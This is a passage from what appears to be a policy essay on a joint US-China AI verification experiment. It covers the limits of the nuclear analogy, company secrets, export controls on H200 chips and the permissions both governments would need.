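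The nuclear comparison may mislead. Panda and Chris LaRoche wrote a 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs* on its problems, though Panda and McKeon think it still gives useful guidance in some areas, including verification. Daley calls the analogy methodological, not strategic. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides' acceptance that neither could escape destruction, and a race that one side might win for good offers no such basis. The 1988 experiment still shows how to test instruments under distrust, because random draws and duplicate equipment work the same way whatever the strategic balance, but it can't show whether the two governments will want to limit AI.

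Private companies own most of the secrets in AI. In 1988 each government owned the bomb and the test site, and could decide what to show. Under an AI agreement, laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers would do much of the work, and each has different secrets to protect. Using an open model avoids this problem in a first experiment, but the next stage would need a company to lend a proprietary one. Some company employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, and IFP notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would support managing the pace. But letting a foreign attack team near a model would be harder for a company than supporting the idea. It would probably want its own engineers on the team defending the model and a promise of compensation if the model leaked.

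Export controls could stop the project before it starts. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, so moving the clusters to a third country might not be enough to avoid the limits. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule. Technical advice on the equipment could also need a license, since American controls cover items such as encryption software.

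The organizers could use Nvidia's H200, which Bessent describes as the most advanced chip China can buy with a license. Amodo's pilot uses the same chip, so its results would carry over directly. Using American chips in one cluster and Chinese chips in the other would avoid some of the legal trouble, but different types of chip round numbers differently, so the checks would have to tolerate larger mismatches, which would make cheating easier to hide. Even with the H200, the Commerce Department might have to approve Chinese engineers' access to the clusters, and Beijing would have to let them go. Applying for both permissions before buying any hardware would show, at little cost, whether each government wants the experiment.
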